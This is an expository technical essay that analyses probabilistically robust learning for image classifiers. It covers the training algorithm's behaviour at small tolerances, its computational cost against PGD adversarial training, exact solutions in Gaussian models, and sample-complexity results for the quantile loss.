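These settings work poorly at small tolerances. Every loss above the threshold raises α by η_α/(ρM), but α can fall by at most η_α per update. At ρ = 0.01 and M = 20, each loss above α adds 5. If α starts at 0, all twenty losses lie above it, and the first update sends α to 99. It then falls by 1 per update, so after ten updates in total it is still at 90, far above any ordinary loss. All the terms in the training step are therefore zero, and the network learns nothing from the example.

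The pseudocode gives no starting value for α, so this outcome assumes one natural choice and does not describe an actual training run. Bungert and colleagues successfully trained networks at ρ = 0.01 in the code framework released with the original paper. They used M = 20 and T = 5, and reduced the step size to 0.1 for MNIST at this tolerance. Under the printed rule, even that step size would move α from 0 to 9.9, so the code presumably starts or scales α differently.

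### What twenty draws can resolve

Even if α reaches its exact minimum, the number of samples limits how small a tolerance the algorithm can train for. With twenty draws, the algorithm uses the ten highest losses at ρ = 0.5, the two highest at ρ = 0.1, and the single highest at ρ = 0.05. It can't use fewer than one draw, so every smaller ρ gives the same objective as ρ = 0.05. On average, 1/21 of the perturbation set, or 4.8%, has a higher loss than the highest of twenty random draws, so setting ρ to 0.01 here means training for a tolerance of roughly 5%.

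In the earlier example, the loss is 0.1 on 99% of the cube and 4.6 on the remaining 1%, so the tail mean at ρ = 0.01 is 4.6. Twenty draws include a point from the high-loss region only 18% of the time, so the highest sampled loss averages about 0.92, a fifth of the tail mean.

New draws for each update of α are meant to avoid this bias. If α has settled at the quantile of the whole perturbation set rather than of one sample, the training step is correct on average, but it varies widely. At ρ = 0.01, 82% of the steps contain no draw from the worst 1% of a picture's perturbations, so that picture does not change the network. In the other 18%, each draw from that worst 1% counts with weight 5. The total weight on the tail averages 1 over many steps, with a standard deviation of 2.2 at ρ = 0.01, 0.67 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.22 at ρ = 0.5. The steps at ρ = 0.01 would need about 2,000 draws per picture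 to be as steady as those at ρ = 0.5.

The same difficulty arises when the tail mean is taken over training examples instead of perturbations. According to *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, the standard formula works well for convex problems but fails when used to train deep networks on small batches, probably because the gradient estimates vary too much. The paper proposes starting from the mean loss and moving away from it gradually. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give algorithms for convex losses with a bound on the number of gradient computations that grows in proportion to the uncertainty level, in effect 1/ρ, where earlier bounds grew with its square. They also prove that these algorithms are optimal in the worst case, so some of the added computation is unavoidable.

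Measurements by Bungert and colleagues fit this account. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with the original method at four tolerances and scored all of them on the same strict test, ProbAcc(0.01). The score was lowest, at 69.96%, when the training tolerance matched the test's (ρ = 0.01). It rose to 78.28% at ρ = 0.1, 80.87% at 0.3 and 81.57% at 0.5. Clean accuracy also rose, from 81.73% at ρ = 0.01 to 90.74% at 0.5. A stricter objective might lower clean accuracy, but it should raise quantile accuracy. At ρ = 0.01 both were lower, which points to a failure of optimisation rather than a trade-off. Bungert and colleagues list computing the tail mean at very small tolerances as a limitation of the existing algorithms.

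Sampling also limits how close the algorithm can get to adversarial training. Robey and colleagues say that it is guaranteed to interpolate between the noise average and the worst case. The tail mean does approach the essential supremum as ρ goes to 0, but the algorithm uses only random draws from r. With M = 20, T = 10 and the 115 passes through the data that they used for CIFAR-10, it evaluates 23,000 perturbations of each picture. In the earlier example, fewer than one random perturbation in 50 million crosses the flat decision boundary, so 23,000 draws would almost certainly include none that cross it, however small ρ is.

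### Tolerances of 1 and above

Robey and colleagues tried eight values of ρ: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At ρ = 1, the tail mean is the noise average. Above 1, there is no tail mean, and the formula has no minimum. Its slope in α is at least 1 − 1/ρ, which is positive, so lowering α always lowers the expression and the search would never end.

In practice, the algorithm updates α only T times. With ρ = 4 and a step size of 1.0, each update lowers α by at least 0.75, so ten updates take it below zero from any starting value up to 7.5. Cross-entropy losses are never negative, so α is then below every loss, and the excess over α is the loss minus a constant. The training step is therefore the same as in noise augmentation with twenty draws per image, except that the gradient is divided by ρ.

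Dividing the objective by 4 does not change which classifier minimises it, but it can affect training. For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Dividing the loss gradient by 4 but not the penalty has the same effect as using a quarter of the learning rate and four times the weight decay. For MNIST, they used Adadelta, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their typical size, so the division should make almost no difference.

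The search over eight tolerances was therefore narrower than it looks. If α reaches its exact minimum on each sample, 0.01 and 0.05 give the same objective, the four values from 1 upwards are versions of noise augmentation, and only 0.1 and 0.5 give distinct tail means. Robey and colleagues found that larger tolerances tended to do better, but they do not say which worked best on each dataset. If it was 1 or more, the advantage they report over noise augmentation cannot come from the tail, and would have to come from the number of draws or the altered balance between loss and weight decay. Later measurements give some reason to suspect this but do not prove it. With tolerances up to 0.5, Bungert and colleagues got at most 81.57% on ProbAcc(0.01), compared with 88.55% in the original paper. They used the published settings where they could but selected their networks by clean accuracy, which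 may explain part of the difference.

### Counting the cost

In their abstract, Robey and colleagues claim a "considerably lower computational cost relative to adversarial training". They give no training times to support this, but we can roughly estimate the difference by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the loss on one perturbed picture. A backward pass computes the gradient and, as a rule of thumb, takes about twice as long.

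Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD, the setting used in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, takes ten forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and one more of each to update the weights. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit of computation and a backward pass as 2, that is 33 units per image. The new algorithm, with T = 10 updates of α and M = 20 draws, takes 200 forward passes to set α. The training step then needs gradients for all twenty draws, which adds 40 units if the program reuses the last set of losses and 60 if it recomputes them. The total is 240 to 260 units, seven or eight times as much computation as PGD training. With T = 5 it is still more than four times as much. Even with T = 1 the algorithm takes at least 60 units, and the twenty backward passes account for 40 of those, which is already more than the 33 for PGD training.

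The claim would be true for fewer draws. With M = 5 and T = 1, the method takes 15 units of computation, less than half as many as PGD, but Robey and colleagues chose M = 20 because smaller values gave less robust networks. A graphics processor can run the twenty draws in parallel because they are independent, whereas each PGD step has to wait for the one before. If the network is too small to keep the processor fully busy, the difference in elapsed time will therefore be smaller than the difference in computation.

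Much of the computation goes into the repeated updates of α, which are not strictly necessary. A program could draw twenty perturbations once, sort their losses and read off the exact tail of the sample. Only the draws in the tail would then need a gradient. At ρ = 0.1, this means twenty forward passes, then a forward and a backward pass for each of the two highest losses, for a total of 26 units, slightly less than PGD. At ρ = 0.5, with ten draws in the tail, the total would be 50. This version would have the sampling bias that new draws are meant to avoid, but a search for α that stops after five or ten large steps barely avoids it either.

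## Exact solutions in Gaussian models

The training algorithm replaces the quantile with a tail mean and estimates that mean from twenty random draws, so a trained network may be far from the true solution of the objective. Robey and colleagues derived the exact solution among linear classifiers for a simple Gaussian model. They use it to argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears in high dimensions for any tolerance above zero.

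### Two Gaussian classes

In the model, the label y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise. Within each class, the d-dimensional input x follows a normal distribution with centre yμ and standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the data form two round clouds centred at μ and −μ. The perturbation set is a Euclidean ball of radius ε, the distribution r is uniform over it, and the loss is the 0-1 loss.

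Suppose the two classes are equally common and μ has length 2. The best classifier for unperturbed inputs picks the nearer centre, given by the sign of x·μ. Each centre lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so the error rate is Φ(−2), or 2.28%, where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. An attacker with ε = 1 can push every input one unit towards the boundary, which raises the error rate to Φ(−1), or 15.9%.

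Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier does better against this attacker. An attack in effect expands a classifier's error region by ε in every direction. Among all regions with the same probability under a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability from this expansion, so a flat boundary is best.

### The best linear classifier

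Robey and colleagues extend this result to the quantile objective. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, where w has length 1, and answers +1 if the score is above a threshold c. A perturbation δ, drawn uniformly from a ball, adds w·δ to the score. Let v_ρ be the distance from the ball's centre at which a plane cuts off a cap containing a share ρ of the volume, so that w·δ is above v_ρ for a share ρ of perturbations and below −v_ρ for another share ρ. Because the ball is round, v_ρ is the same for every w.

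An input of class +1 with score s gets the wrong label when w·δ is less than c − s. This happens on more than a share ρ of the ball exactly when s is less than c + v_ρ. By the same reasoning, an input of class −1 fails when its score is greater than c − v_ρ. The scores are normal with mean w·μ in one class and −w·μ in the other, so the share of failed inputs is

π · Φ(c + v_ρ − w·μ) + (1 − π) · Φ(−c + v_ρ − w·μ).

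This is the ordinary error rate for two classes whose centres lie closer to the boundary by v_ρ. It falls as w·μ grows, so the best w points along μ, where w·μ equals the length ‖μ‖. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best threshold,

c = ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖ − v_ρ)),

provided v_ρ is smaller than ‖μ‖. This is Proposition 4.1 of the original paper. The tolerance enters only by shortening the class mean from ‖μ‖ to ‖μ‖ − v_ρ. At ρ = 0, v_ρ equals ε and the formula gives the adversarial solution. At ρ = 1/2, the plane passes through the centre of the ball, v_ρ is 0, and the formula gives the best classifier for unperturbed inputs.

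The proof in the paper's appendix shifts the threshold by ρ, but the correct shift is v_ρ, as in the proposition itself. With the proof's version, setting ρ = 0 would leave the threshold unshifted and give the clean solution instead of the adversarial one.

Robey and colleagues prove that this classifier is the best linear one and leave open whether a curved boundary could do better. It could do only slightly better in the example, because the linear classifier has a quantile error of 2.51% at ρ = 0.01 when d = 3,072, and no classifier can have one below 2.28%, the lowest possible clean error. This limit holds because at most one of the two labels can pass at any point when ρ is below 1/2. A rule that gives each point its passing label is therefore an ordinary classifier, and its clean error is no higher than the original classifier's quantile error.

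### How dimension weakens random perturbations

The figure of 2.51% follows from the size of the cap. Almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a random perturbation has length almost exactly ε. The squares of its d coordinates sum to about ε², and all directions are equally likely, so a typical coordinate is about ε/√d. When d is large, each coordinate is close to normally distributed, which gives the approximation already used for flat boundaries, v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d.

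With ε = 1 and d = 3,072, v_ρ is 0.042 at ρ = 0.01, so the classes behave as if their centres were 1.958 from the boundary instead of 2. At ρ = 10⁻⁶, v_ρ is 0.086 and the error rate is 2.78%. Making the tolerance ten thousand times stricter therefore only about doubles v_ρ. Raising v_ρ to 0.5, half of ε, would require a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁹⁴. This figure uses the exact volume of the cap, because the normal approximation fails that far into the tail.

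The dimension matters far more than the tolerance. With ε = 1, ‖μ‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.01 throughout, exact cap volumes give:

| Dimension d | 1 | 10 | 100 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap distance v_ρ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Error at ρ = 0.01 | 15.4% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The last column corresponds to the size of a typical ImageNet input. In one dimension, tolerating errors on 1% of perturbations makes almost no difference, because the ball is an interval and a random point often lands near one of its ends.

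The effect was known before probabilistically robust learning. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that random noise must be larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor proportional to √d to change a linear classifier's prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen directions, and shows that the factor is then √(d/m). If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the smallest successful one.

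The tolerance ρ also corresponds to a number of attack directions. An attacker who controls m random directions can move the score by about ε√(m/d). Setting this equal to v_ρ gives m ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)², which is about 5 at ρ = 0.01 and 23 at ρ = 10⁻⁶, whatever the dimension. In the linear model, being right on 99% of random perturbations is therefore roughly as demanding as resisting an attacker who controls five random directions out of 3,072.

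### The jump at ρ = 0

Robey and colleagues compare the best achievable quantile error with the best achievable clean error. For any fixed ρ in (0, 1/2], the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, while at ρ = 0 it stays constant as d grows. They call this a phase transition. At any given dimension, v_ρ approaches ε continuously as ρ falls to zero, so the jump exists only in the limit of infinite d. But at d = 3,072, the change already happens at values of ρ too small to matter in practice.

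The paper's appendix calls this result "a blessing of high dimensions" because a vanishingly small share of perturbations causes nearly all the excess error of the worst case. A classifier that gives up robustness to this share can be robust to all other perturbations with almost no excess error.

The same formula can also be interpreted less favorably, as showing that the error rate is low because the requirement is easy to meet. In high dimensions, random perturbations of a fixed length hardly change the score. At ρ = 0.01, an input meets the requirement if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 0.042 away from it, whereas resisting the attacker requires a distance of at least 1.

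With balanced classes, the second reading is clearly better. The best threshold is then zero at every tolerance, so the sign of x·μ is the best classifier for clean inputs, for ρ = 0.01 and for the worst case. The error rates of 2.28%, 2.51% and 15.9% all come from this classifier. Adversarial training would not reduce clean accuracy here, so probabilistically robust learning has no lost accuracy to recover. Dobriban and colleagues state that balanced classes involve no trade-off in this model. Robey and colleagues infer a trade-off from the constant gap at ρ = 0, but that gap only shows that attacks do damage.

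In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, a classifier meets the weaker requirement but is still vulnerable to a small adversarial change. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can label all the images correctly from their total brightness, without using the direction of the line. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and a = 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 brightness levels, every image lies 0.1 from the decision boundary. With ε = 1, only about 0.3% of random perturbations cross the boundary, so the classifier has a perfect ProbAcc(0.01). An attacker can defeat it by changing every pixel by slightly more than a.

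The claim that the gap vanishes also depends on holding the Euclidean radius fixed as the dimension grows. Image experiments usually fix how far each pixel can move, so the Euclidean length of a random perturbation grows with √d and cancels the shrinkage. If the weights are spread over many pixels, v_ρ at ρ = 0.01 then stays at about 1.34 times the permitted change per pixel as the dimension grows, while the distance that an attacker can move the score increases.

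### When the best classifiers differ

Small changes to the model make the trade-off real, and then the proposers have a stronger case. One such change is to make one class rarer. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. Combining their formulas with v_ρ for d = 3,072 gives the following:

| Classifier optimised for | Threshold | Clean error | Error at ρ = 0.01 | Error under attack |
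|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.69 | 11.2% | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Tolerance ρ = 0.01 | 0.71 | 11.2% | 11.5% | 20.7% |
| Worst case | 1.39 | 13.7% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

The worst-case classifier protects the common class by misclassifying more of the rare one. It misses 65% of unperturbed positive inputs, compared with 38% for the clean classifier. The quantile objective's solution is almost the same as the clean classifier, so it avoids these extra errors but loses nearly all of the protection.

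Unequal spread has a similar effect, even with balanced classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that if the two clouds share a covariance matrix Σ, the best linear weights against an attacker are proportional to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the radius. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The clean solution puts 15 times as much weight on the second feature, which is small but precise. Against an attacker with radius 1, the best solution puts three times as much weight on the first, and the clean error rises from 0.016% to 1.8%. The quantile solution follows from the same formula with v_ρ as the radius. At ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072, it still puts 13 times as much weight on the second feature.

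A cube-shaped perturbation set has the same consequence for a different reason. The best linear classifier against an attacker then uses each feature's mean reduced by ε, and drops features whose mean is smaller than ε. In an example with balanced classes, one feature has mean 1.5 and 10,000 features have mean 0.02, all with standard deviation 1, and each feature can move by up to 0.03. The clean solution uses every feature and errs on 0.6% of inputs. The worst-case solution keeps only the strong feature and errs on 6.7% of clean inputs. Under attack, it errs on 7.1%, compared with 46.7% for the clean solution. At ρ = 0.01 the clean solution has a quantile error of about 0.7%, so optimising for that tolerance would hardly change it. Here the quantile objective preserves six points of clean accuracy by keeping the weak features, which an attacker can reverse.

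### Linear regression

Robey and colleagues find the same pattern when the task is to predict a number. The inputs are standard normal, the target is y = θ₀·x plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the loss is the squared error of a prediction θ·x. If e is the error on the unperturbed input, the largest loss in the ball is (|e| + ε‖θ‖)². In high dimensions, the ρ-quantile loss for a small tolerance is approximately

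e² + 2|e| · ε‖θ‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d.

The second term differs between the paper's lemma and its proof, and both omit the absolute value, but the paper correctly concludes that the extra loss shrinks like 1/√d.

When σ, ε and the length of θ₀ all equal 1 and d = 3,072, the true weights θ₀ have an average squared error of 1 on clean inputs, an average quantile loss of 1.07 at ρ = 0.01, and an average worst-case loss of 3.6. The lowest average worst-case loss a linear predictor can achieve is 2, with all its weights set to zero. The quantile solution shrinks the true weights by only about 3.5%. Regression therefore has a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness even in the simplest version of the model, and a small tolerance ρ removes nearly all of it.

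### From linear classifiers to networks

These calculations cover linear predictors and, mostly, uniform noise in a round ball. The shape of the noise matters because a cube, unlike a ball, differs by direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, show that for a cube, the advantage of a worst-case perturbation over random noise depends on how a linear classifier spreads its weights. The advantage is a factor of order √d if the weights point in a random direction. This factor disappears if the classifier reads a single pixel, since a random change to that pixel is often close to the largest allowed. They extend the result to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the input.

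Passing the test also guarantees less when the boundary is curved. With a linear classifier, an input that passes at tolerance ρ is at least v_ρ from the nearest error. A network could pass at ρ = 1% and still err right next to the input, in a region that fills far less than 1% of the ball. Curvature doesn't help a classifier keep its errors farther away, either. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that for data on a high-dimensional sphere, any model with a given error rate has an average distance to the nearest error that is at most on the order of 1/√d, where d is the dimension. It also proves that this distance is largest when the error region is a spherical cap, which is the shape a linear boundary cuts from the sphere.

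Measurements suggest that the linear picture is a fair approximation for many networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started from the linear prediction for CIFAR-10 that if 1% of noisy copies at a typical distance of 5.54 get the wrong label, the nearest error should be 0.23 away. They then measured the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error PGD found for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. Most images lay close to the prediction, for both ordinary networks and networks trained on noise.

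In a linear classifier, the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error determine each other. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed the most from this relationship. Its nearest errors were farther away than its error rate under noise would predict. A model built on linear classifiers therefore cannot represent this part of what adversarial training does for a deep network.

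## How many examples the objective needs

The Gaussian solutions assume that the data distribution is known. A learner has only a finite set of examples, and a classifier that does well on them may do worse on new ones. Robey and colleagues also claim that the quantile objective can need far fewer examples than adversarial training, but their proof covers one specially constructed family of classifiers. At every tolerance, there are other families for which a method that must choose its classifier from the family cannot learn the quantile objective, however many examples it has.

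### Learning from a class of classifiers

A learner chooses from a hypothesis class, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of a given network's weights. The sample complexity of the class is the smallest number of examples N that lets the learner, for every data distribution and with probability at least 1 − β, choose a hypothesis whose expected loss is within γ of the lowest in the class. The class is not learnable if, for some β and γ, no finite N is enough.

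For the ordinary 0-1 loss, N depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, some member of the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the classifiers on a line that answer −1 to the left of some threshold and +1 to the right have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left point of a pair +1 and the right point −1. A class is learnable exactly when V is finite, and N then grows roughly like V/γ². The learner only has to return the member with the fewest errors on the training examples.

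Such a learner is proper, meaning it always returns a member of the class. Training a network of fixed architecture is proper. An improper learner may return a predictor outside the class, such as a majority vote among several members.

The robust loss at x depends on the labels a classifier gives across the whole perturbation set, so two classifiers can agree at x and still have different robust losses there. The number of examples needed then depends on the patterns of robust losses the hypothesis class can produce, and even a class with a VC dimension of 1 can produce a great many.

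### The adversarial case

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is not enough for proper adversarially robust learning. They start with m examples, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in their class has its own string of m bits. It wrongly predicts −1 at one point in the perturbation set of each example whose bit is 1, and predicts +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers predict −1 at the same point.

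This class cannot shatter two points, so its VC dimension is at most 1. If both are error points of the same classifier, every member gives them the same label. If they are error points of different classifiers, no member labels both −1. But an attacker can find the error points, so each classifier fails on exactly the examples whose bit is 1. The class has a classifier for every string of bits, so the adversarial losses shatter all m examples.

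The construction that defeats every proper learner uses 3m examples and only the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of the examples, and the learner sees m draws without knowing which 2m they come from. The classifier that fails on the m examples that never occur has zero loss, but the learner cannot identify it. Any classifier the learner chooses fails on m examples, and even if it avoids failing on those the learner has seen, at least half of the unseen ones belong to the distribution. Averaged over the possible distributions, at least m/2 of the failures therefore fall on the 2m examples that do occur, so the expected loss is at least 1/4. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, for some distribution the loss is greater than 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

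This argument needs a different class for each sample size. Montasser and colleagues combine these classes into one that still has a VC dimension of at most 1, but that no proper learner can learn from any finite number of examples.

An improper learner can succeed on the same data by taking a majority vote among any three classifiers. No two classifiers share an error point, so the vote is +1 everywhere and always correct. Montasser and colleagues prove that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, although the number of examples is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives both results in the same form. Robey and colleagues write in a footnote that adversarial problems can be "unlearnable", but they leave out the restriction to proper learners.

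### A class that becomes easy

Robey and colleagues adapt this construction to the quantile loss in Proposition 4.2. According to the proposition, for any threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2 there is a hypothesis class whose sample complexity is proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) when the tolerance ρ is 0 but constant when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

If ρ₀ is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, the construction has 11 examples with separate perturbation sets and 2,048 classifiers, one for each string of 11 bits. A classifier has a small error region, instead of an error point, in the perturbation set of each example whose bit is 1. Each region fills at most ρ₀/11 of the set, or about 0.009%. A perturbation set must hold 1,024 such regions, which together fill at most an eleventh of it.

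At ρ = 0, a single region of positive probability makes a classifier fail, so the losses shatter all 11 examples. At ρ = 2⁻¹⁰, every classifier passes on every input labelled +1, because even a perturbation set centred elsewhere can overlap at most 11 of a classifier's regions, whose total probability is at most ρ₀. Every classifier fails on inputs labelled −1, because it predicts +1 almost everywhere.

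Robey and colleagues give the VC dimension of the losses above the threshold as 1. Their argument implies that it is 0, since all 2,048 classifiers have the same loss on every input. The problem becomes easy because a learner can return any of the classifiers and get the same objective value.

The proof also has a gap at ρ = 0, where it infers the number of examples from the VC dimension of the losses. That inference is valid for ordinary classification, but Montasser and colleagues point out that for other losses a class can be learnable without a finite VC dimension. In the class the proof uses, the classifier whose bits are all 0 answers +1 everywhere. It never fails on an input labelled +1, and no other member does better on inputs labelled −1, so it is the best choice for every distribution, and a learner can return it without looking at any data. The paper defines sample complexity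 as the number of examples needed to estimate the lowest achievable loss. That number is also no larger at ρ = 0 than above the threshold, because in both cases the lowest achievable loss is the share of inputs labelled −1.

One can easily repair the gap by keeping only the classifiers that fail on exactly a third of the examples, as in the earlier proof. The number of examples a proper learner needs at ρ = 0 then grows with the size of the construction, while above the threshold the classifiers are still indistinguishable. The repaired version allows a larger difference than the one in the proposition. ρ₀ does not determine the number of perturbation sets, because smaller error regions leave room for more classifiers. At the same threshold of 2⁻¹⁰, one could build the class on a thousand examples or a million.

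A small tolerance can remove an arbitrarily large sample requirement, but the result shows only that hypothesis classes with this property exist. The class also depends on the threshold, and if the tolerance is smaller than the error regions, the class is as hard to learn as at ρ = 0. In their list of contributions, Robey and colleagues omit this qualification and write that "the sample complexity of our probabilistically robust learning is the same as ERM".

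### A hard class for every tolerance

Raman, Subedi and Tewari show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee proper learnability under the quantile 0-1 loss. For every 0 ≤ ρ < 1, they construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under this loss. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls or cubes, and the perturbation distribution r is uniform over them, as in the image experiments.

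A tolerance makes small error regions harmless only if the classifier has few other errors. Raman and colleagues therefore use up the whole tolerance by making every classifier err on the same region of each perturbation set, which fills exactly a fraction ρ of the set. Each classifier also has tiny error regions of its own in the perturbation sets of the examples whose bit is 1, so it errs on slightly more than ρ of the perturbations there and fails, while it still passes on the examples whose bit is 0.

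The shared regions do not raise the VC dimension, because all the classifiers give the same label there. The bits again determine the losses, so the rest of the argument carries over with the same constants. For any sample size m and any proper learner, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero quantile loss, but the learner has probability at least 1/7 of returning a classifier that fails on more than 1/8 of inputs. Combining the classes for all m again gives a single class that no proper learner can learn from a finite sample.

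The theorem also covers ρ = 0, where the earlier result does not quite apply. The error points of Montasser and colleagues have probability zero under a uniform r, so they do not affect the essential supremum, whereas the private regions here have positive probability.

The construction relies on extremely small differences in error rate. For m = 11, it uses 33 examples, and at ρ = 0.01 a private region fills at most about one part in nine billion of its perturbation set. A classifier passes if it errs on exactly 1% of perturbations and fails if it errs on 1.00000001%. No test by random sampling could detect this difference, but the theorem assumes that the learner knows every loss exactly. There is no reason to expect a trained network's error rates to fall this close to the tolerance. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee based on VC dimension alone, which would be needed to show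 that the quantile objective is as easy to learn as the ordinary one.

The difficulty again comes from requiring the learner to return a member of the class. A majority vote among three classifiers errs only on the shared regions, since their private regions do not overlap, so it errs on exactly a share ρ of perturbations and passes on every example. The vote handles the hard data in the proof, but it is not a learning method for all classes. Raman and colleagues analyze only proper learners, partly because training a network by gradient descent is proper learning. They leave open which classes a proper learner can learn under the quantile loss.

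They do show that the impossibility requires an infinite perturbation set. If the set has only K perturbations, minimising the average quantile loss on the training examples works, with

N proportional to ( V · ln K + ln(1/β) ) / γ².

The proof replaces each example with its K perturbed copies. This turns n examples into nK points, and a class of VC dimension V can label these in at most about (nK)^V ways. Each pattern of losses comes from at least one of these labellings, so the class cannot produce all 2ⁿ patterns once n is much larger than V · ln K.

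This result covers digital pictures. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by a whole number of levels from −8 to 8, then K is 17 to the power 3,072 and ln K is about 8,700. The class is learnable, but the bound is thousands of times larger than for unperturbed inputs. If the perturbations are instead the combinations of two flips and 81 crops, K is only 162 and ln K is about 5.

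### Losses without a jump

The quantile 0-1 loss is hard to learn because it jumps from 0 to 1 when q, the probability that a random perturbation fools the classifier, passes ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that a limit on the slope is enough to avoid the problem. A function is L-Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds L. For any loss that is an L-Lipschitz function of the margin 1 − 2q, a learner that minimises the average loss on the training examples comes within γ of the best member, with probability at least 1 − β, if N is at least of the order of

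( V · L² · ln(L/γ) + ln(1/β) ) / γ².

This bound applies to the softened error, min(q/ρ, 1). The softened error has slope 1/ρ as a function of q and slope L = 1/(2ρ) as a function of the margin, so L² is 25 at ρ = 0.1 and 2,500 at ρ = 0.01. For γ = 0.05, the main term in the bound is about 150 times larger at ρ = 0.01 than at ρ = 0.1, and about 30,000 times larger than at ρ = 1, where the softened error is the error rate under noise. The bound is an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so the true number may grow more slowly.

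The proof uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well members of the class can match random labels on n points. For a class of VC dimension V, it falls roughly as √(V/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Averaging each classifier's answers over the perturbations cannot increase the complexity, because the best match for an average is never better than the average of the best matches. Applying a loss with slope at most L then multiplies the complexity by at most L. The training loss is therefore close to the expected loss for all members of the class at once, so the member with the lowest training loss has nearly the lowest expected loss.

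The last multiplication fails for the hard threshold, which has no finite L. In the hard class for m = 11, the values of q on any one example differ by at most about one part in nine billion, but the jump at the threshold turns that difference into a pass or a fail. At ρ = 0.01, the softened error magnifies a difference in q by a factor of at most 100.

This does not make the hard class useful, because every classifier in it errs on at least a share ρ of the perturbations of every example and so has a softened error of 1. The learner's softened error is close to the best in the class only because the best is also 1. Replacing the threshold with the softened error makes learning possible by changing which classifiers count as good.

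A finite VC dimension is not always necessary either. Raman and colleagues consider classifiers on a line that output the sign of sin(ωx), one for each frequency ω. This class has infinite VC dimension. Suppose a perturbation multiplies x by a random number between −1 and 1. Opposite multipliers are equally likely and give opposite labels, so q is 1/2 for every nonzero x and ω. As in Proposition 4.2, learning is easy because the perturbations give all these classifiers the same loss on any nonzero input.

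None of these bounds is small enough to certify a real network. Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has about 11 million weights, and the VC dimension of such networks is typically at least of that order, but the dataset has only 50,000 training pictures. The theorems also assume two classes and an exact minimiser. Later analyses of particular training methods use the algorithm's stability instead of the VC dimension.

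### Training to a stricter standard

The hard threshold becomes learnable if the learner has some room for error. Raman and colleagues let it minimise the quantile loss at a tolerance ρ* but judge the result at a larger tolerance ρ. With enough examples, the share of inputs that fail at ρ is then at most γ above the lowest share that any member achieves at ρ*. The number of examples is of the order of

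( V/(ρ − ρ*)² · ln(1/((ρ − ρ*)γ)) + ln(1/β) ) / γ².

The proof uses a ramp that is 0 up to q = ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at q = ρ. The ramp lies between the two threshold losses, and because its slope is finite, its training average is close to its expected value. The learner never needs to compute the ramp. With ρ* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.02, the slope is 100, the same as the softened error's at ρ = 0.01.

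The theorem gives a reason to train at a smaller tolerance than the one used in the final test. Bungert and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, but the theorem assumes exact minimisation, and the training algorithm is unreliable at small tolerances.

Setting ρ* to zero and replacing the essential supremum with the maximum gives a guarantee for adversarial training. If a learner finds the member of the class with the lowest average worst-case 0-1 loss on the training examples, that member's quantile error at tolerance ρ is at most γ above the best worst-case error in the class. This takes on the order of V/(ρ²γ²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. That number is linear in V, while the improper learner for full adversarial robustness sometimes needs exponentially many examples. For a fixed γ, four times as much data roughly halves the smallest tolerance the theorem covers.

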